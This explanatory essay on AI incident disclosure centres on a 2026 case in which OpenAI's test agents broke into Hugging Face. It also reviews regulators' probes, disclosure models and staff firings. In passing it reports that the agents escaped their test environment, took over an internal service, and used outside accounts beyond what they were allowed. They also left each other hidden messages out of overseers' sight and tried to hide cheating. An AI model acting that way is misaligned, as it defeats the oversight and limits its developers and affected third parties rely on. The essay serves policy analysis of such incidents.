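The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI developers had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC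 is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

The FTC was using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. This power lets the FTC compel companies to produce incident records that SB 53 would not have required them to file. But the FTC usually keeps such documents confidential, so its investigators may learn much that affected companies and the public don't.

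California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on November 16. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and not SB 53, perhaps because another part of the state government had already said that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

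According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI has described far fewer cases in public. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, since it might include agents that briefly reached a website they shouldn't have. Still, Casar and his colleagues had asked for much the same number in August, and the public learned this one only because California sued.

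Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and worked constructively with Bonta's office. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

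These are allegations, and not every detail in the complaint is reliable. It states that OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI's account says that its own alert of July 19 had already shown that the agents were out of control, and that OpenAI learned what they had done from Hugging Face's reply the next day.

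The complaint is more persuasive about the subpoenas, because a court can compare what Bonta asked for with what OpenAI sent. The redacted messages may help OpenAI if most of them were warnings to affected companies, because that would mean OpenAI has privately notified many more organisations than it has named in public.

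## How an AI developer should disclose an incident

No law clearly specified what OpenAI should publish about the Hugging Face attack, so the company had to decide. A developer in that position can publish early and add updates, wait until it has settled the facts, or tell an authority in confidence first and the public later. Wei and Heim found in 2025 that researchers mostly favour some kind of incident reporting but propose conflicting designs for it.

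### Three approaches

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, thinks policy should above all "maximize rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation" (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). AI systems change so quickly that a test can expose a risk that neither the developer nor a regulator foresaw, and other developers need to hear about it.

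The July attack is good evidence for this view. OpenAI's July 21 statement had gaps, but it was enough to make Anthropic search its own records, where it found three break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI had said nothing until its technical report, that search might have started five weeks later.

OpenAI defended waiting to release the details. A spokesperson told Forlini on July 24 that the company would publish its findings "once the review is complete". The August report was much better than anything OpenAI could have written in July, but outsiders can't distinguish a company that is still checking from one that is stalling. Investigations also have no clear end point. When OpenAI published its report, it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings, which may be what other developers could learn most from.

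In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026) propose a version of confidential reporting in which the government would protect trade secrets but could still warn the public and other vulnerable companies. They suggest that when a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough account later. They think events like the Hugging Face breach might allow a fairly relaxed timetable.

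An authority that receives reports from several companies could also connect them. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about its intruder by July 16. If OpenAI had reported on July 6 that its agents had taken over part of its test environment, someone with both reports might have called OpenAI several days before July 20. This is speculative, and it assumes the authority has enough expert staff to notice the resemblance.

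The United States had no obvious office of that kind. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for public incident reporting. The White House had shown companies the final text at a meeting in August but had not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were relying largely on memory. A confidential report would also have helped Anthropic only if the authority had passed on the warning.

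### Lessons from software flaws and aviation

When security researchers find a flaw in someone else's software, they normally tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, and publish afterwards. OpenAI has a written policy for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. It may publish if, for example, the maker gives permission, there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or the maker doesn't respond.

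OpenAI followed this practice promptly on July 6, when it reported the flaw in its package service to JFrog, the software's maker. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it didn't warn other developers that week that its agents had been working together. The flaw was probably easier to report because OpenAI had a rule for reporting software flaws and an obvious recipient, but had neither for reporting misbehaving agents.

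A researcher who reports a flaw can go public if the maker stalls, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. The comparison does not hold when a developer's agents misbehave inside its own systems, because usually no outsider can apply that pressure. Hugging Face could after the July attack, since it had its own logs and had already announced the intrusion, but no outsider could after the June 27 alert.

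Aviation regulators have done more to make people willing to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US Federal Aviation Administration. People in aviation can therefore report a mistake without sending it straight to the regulator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU regulation that combines mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", which roughly means not punishing honest mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to change the EU's AI incident rules along similar lines, by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators.

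These protections fit individuals better than companies. The on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 would probably explain that decision more frankly if they couldn't lose their jobs for doing so. Giving OpenAI the same protection would weaken its incentive to run tests safely.

Air accident investigators also separate facts from causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes a short factual report within about a month of a crash and gives the probable cause much later, often after more than a year. An AI developer could do the same without a change in the law. If OpenAI had done so on July 21, it would not have had to explain its agents' behavior after a single day of investigation.

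### The argument for outside duties

By July 22, Greg Casar was calling for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents," according to Fortune (2026). A day later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Buie-Moltz, the act would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo independent audits.

The case for such duties rests on three premises: only the developer holds the logs, it has commercial reasons to play down an incident, and nobody outside the company can check what it leaves out. If these are true, the public shouldn't have to rely on the developer's judgement about what to disclose.

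Hugging Face recovered thousands of the agents' actions from its own side, but only OpenAI had the complete records of the agents' reasoning, the alerts from its own systems and the evidence of how its staff responded. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a report by the think tank IAPS, concluded that, for now, what policymakers and the public learn about the attack "depends on voluntary disclosure".

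**A developer has commercial reasons to minimise an incident.** OpenAI was seeking government approval for a new model and preparing for a possible stock market listing. According to a Lawfare commentary, the most revealing thing about the incident was OpenAI's account of it, because the company described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. Arnold and Llerena add that under voluntary reporting, companies that report incidents attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

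But OpenAI also revealed in August that its staff had missed warnings, which no outsider could have proved. A developer also has commercial reasons to be candid if it wants customers and regulators to trust it. The premise should therefore be only that a developer has reasons to play down an incident, and that outsiders can't tell how much those reasons shaped a particular statement. The argument still works with this weaker premise.

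Outsiders can't check what a developer leaves out of a disclosure unless the evidence is public. As SiliconANGLE reported, outside researchers uncovered the German wiki incident. They could find the agents' messages only because the agents had left them on a public website. The discovery allowed Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to ask, in a letter of September 9, when OpenAI had learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

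Events that stay inside a developer's systems are much harder to check. OpenAI answered Casar's August questions on August 31, and Casar (2026) called the answers insufficient two days later. Casar complained that OpenAI had declined to describe or count the "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" that it acknowledged in a footnote. Readers of that footnote can't tell how much OpenAI left out.

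The argument is good, but it supports more than a duty to report. A developer can leave an event out of a confidential report to a regulator as well as out of a blog post. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to inspect its records, which is why Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers. A duty to report also can't cover incidents the developer hasn't noticed, so it would have to come with a duty to monitor.

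Disclosure also depends on which events trigger a report. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident, and it depends on facts that often only an investigation can establish. For instance, METR's evidence that the agents had tried to hide their cheating came out five weeks after OpenAI's first statement. Arnold and Llerena would require a brief report whenever an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. The July 5 takeover would have met all three criteria.

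*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests "any unwanted harm to legal rights" as a trigger for reporting, with legal protection for those who report. That would cover agents using a stranger's login, but perhaps not the July 5 takeover, which damaged only OpenAI's own systems. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from the rules on what listed companies must tell investors about cyberattacks. Those rules depend on whether an attack is important to investors, and the misuse of one account on an unnamed service matters mainly to the account's owner.

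OpenAI has begun to set its own standard for disclosure. In September it wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites an OpenAI page with three incident notices and nine misalignment reports. This is progress, but OpenAI still decides what goes on the page.

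### Objections

Early facts are often wrong, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to revise parts of what they published in July.

These mistakes are a good reason for a developer to choose carefully which facts to publish first. It can usually trust the times in its own alert records, but claims about motives or other people's property need more checking. Dated corrections also help, though they rarely reach everyone who read the original.

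Details can also help attackers if they are released before a fix is ready. This is a good reason to withhold the name of unpatched software or the steps of an attack, but an attacker gains nothing from the date of an alert or the number of affected services. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests releasing different levels of detail to the public, to people reproducing the event and to courts. OpenAI did something like this when it gave the agents' transcripts to METR and Redwood Research but not to the public.

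Naming a third party can harm an organisation that did nothing wrong, as happened here to Modal and ExploitGym's university researchers. A developer can avoid this by publishing the number of third parties involved without naming them, but then customers of an unnamed service don't know to check their accounts, and outsiders start guessing. It would be better to ask the service whether it minds being named. Modal seems to have benefited from speaking publicly, because Akshat Bubna could explain that its platform was intact.

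The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. A week after OpenAI published its report, Casar quoted it as evidence of "significant security errors". Casar also wrote that OpenAI had allowed tests to continue after the alerts of June 27 and July 5. This is unfair about July 5, when OpenAI took the compromised service offline, and it resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a shorter report would have caused less trouble. Laseter's "worst scenario" is that companies hide problems because they expect a report to bring automatic punishment or a shutdown.

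Silence also has legal risks. California's complaint is partly about what OpenAI allegedly withheld. A sensible compromise would bar prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that filed it, but let them investigate the incident by other means. Chris Parker, another Darden professor, compares the problem to product recalls, where companies need incentives to reveal defects and credible consequences if they fail to act. But AI developers can rarely identify and fix a fault in a model's behaviour the way a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part.

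### How long the public waited

The delays in this case varied a great deal from one fact to another.

| Fact | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Delay | Delay counted from July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. | July 20 | July 21 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Agents had used an account on another service, Organization 1. | July 20 | July 28 | 8 days | 8 days |
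| Agents had taken control of OpenAI's package service. | July 5 | August 5 | 31 days | 16 days |
| An alert had led staff to the agents' message board. | June 27 | August 26 | 60 days | 37 days |

(Casar's letter dates the Black Hat talk to August 6, which would add a day to the delay for the package service.)

The last column counts the delays from July 20 because saying OpenAI "knew" on June 27 overstates what it understood. On-call staff knew about the alert, but their leaders did not yet grasp what the agents' messages meant. Nobody could have expected a public statement about an alert that seemed minor. By July 20, OpenAI had good reason to look again at earlier trouble in the same tests, so that date is a fairer starting point. The order of the delays is the same from either date.

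Hugging Face also knew whose agents had attacked it and that they had used the Organization 1 account, and these facts came out fastest. Only OpenAI could have revealed how its staff had responded to the June alert. This is consistent with developers disclosing facts sooner when someone else might disclose them, but four facts are too few to establish a pattern.

The older events may simply have taken longer to piece together. This explanation fits the June alert fairly well, because investigators had to find it and work out its significance, but it fits the takeover of the package service less well, because OpenAI had already investigated that in early July.

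The table shows only how long the public waited. The owner of the Organization 1 account may have heard before July 28, later, or never. OpenAI hasn't published the dates it told each affected party, and those dates would be the most useful for judging how it treated them.

### What OpenAI could have written on July 21

OpenAI could have published a much fuller first statement without waiting for new evidence. The left-hand column below lists only what OpenAI had learned by July 21 from its own records or from Hugging Face. The right-hand column shows what OpenAI published.

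| What OpenAI could have disclosed | How it knew | Did it disclose this on July 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Its models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test with reduced safeguards. | It compared findings with Hugging Face on July 20. | Yes |
| Agents got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software. The company was working on a fix, so OpenAI was withholding its name. | It had reported the flaw to the vendor. | Yes |
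| A monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. | Its alert records | No dates |
| OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after asking Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials. | Its own messages | No |
| Other affected parties so far: at least one account on one other service. | It found the account during the investigation. | No |
| Agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal service. | Staff disabled 311 message repositories on July 20. | No |
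| Agents had taken over the same service by July 5. OpenAI had repaired it and resumed tests on July 7. | It had opened a security incident. | No |
| OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running. | It did so on July 20. | Only "strict controls" in general |

The entry on other affected parties gives a count but no names, so it would not have led anyone to Organization 1 or to the exposed files there. OpenAI didn't need to know who owned the account to write "at least one".

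A list of open questions would have been just as useful:

- When did agents first reach the internet, and how long were they there?
- Which other services or accounts did they use?
- What did they take from Hugging Face, and why did they go there?
- Was the takeover in early July connected to the attack?
- Did staff miss any earlier warnings?
- Were other versions of the unreleased model still running?

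OpenAI could have set a date for its next update, perhaps a week later, even if it had little to add by then. It could also have left out its explanation of the agents' motive, since the question about why they attacked Hugging Face addresses the same issue without committing OpenAI to an answer. Arnold and Llerena's own list of unanswered questions included whether the company had seen similar incidents before, which OpenAI could have answered at least partially on the first day.

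This example benefits from hindsight, because the facts in the table come mostly from a report that OpenAI spent weeks preparing. On July 21 those facts were probably scattered among several teams, and the people drafting the statement may not have heard about the July 5 takeover. A company can fix that by making one person responsible for asking every team what it knows before the first statement goes out. The two incidents involved the same software and the same kind of test, so it would have been easy to think of asking about similar incidents.

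### Who may talk to outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can catch some of what a company leaves out, but they need employees who can explain the records. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and that Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

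*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gave both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specifics. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

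Korbak said that OpenAI had explained the firing orally but not in writing, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang described a different reason, access to an executive's email. Wang said OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting work and its IT staff had failed to remove it when asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

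In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

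It's impossible to tell from this who is right. Korbak was describing a conversation that only the people in the room can confirm, and OpenAI hasn't said which rule Korbak broke. It may have good reasons not to, since employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals. The three also reported different reasons for their dismissals, and Wang's had nothing to do with outside reviewers, so the firings are weak evidence of a campaign against METR. They can't have influenced the findings, which METR had published more than a month earlier.

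They could still affect the next investigation, whoever is right. An employee who knows that Korbak lost the job, but not which message caused it, will probably tell reviewers less or send every answer through a lawyer. In August, METR's investigators got most of their transcripts only after objecting that the first batch had gaps. Such gaps are easier to fill when the company's contact feels free to discuss what is missing.

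OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith or take part in an investigation, but it's unclear whether that includes an investigation by an outside group like METR. Helping a reviewer understand a transcript also isn't quite the same as raising a concern. When OpenAI described its work with outside testers, it listed model evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts, but not incident investigations. This fits the researchers' claim that the rules were new.

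A developer needs to limit what its staff share with reviewers, but it can write those limits down before the reviewers arrive. The records of the July attack contained stolen credentials and clues to other affected services, and a careless employee could have done harm by sharing them. The company could name the reviewers' contacts, list what they must withhold (working credentials, the identities of unnamed victims, unpatched flaws) and let them answer any other question within the scope of the review. If managers think a contact has shared too much, the board's Safety and Security Committee could decide, since it has less at stake than the managers whose work is under review. The company should also tell the reviewers if it removes their contact, so that they can mention it in their report, as METR did with the limits OpenAI placed on quotations.
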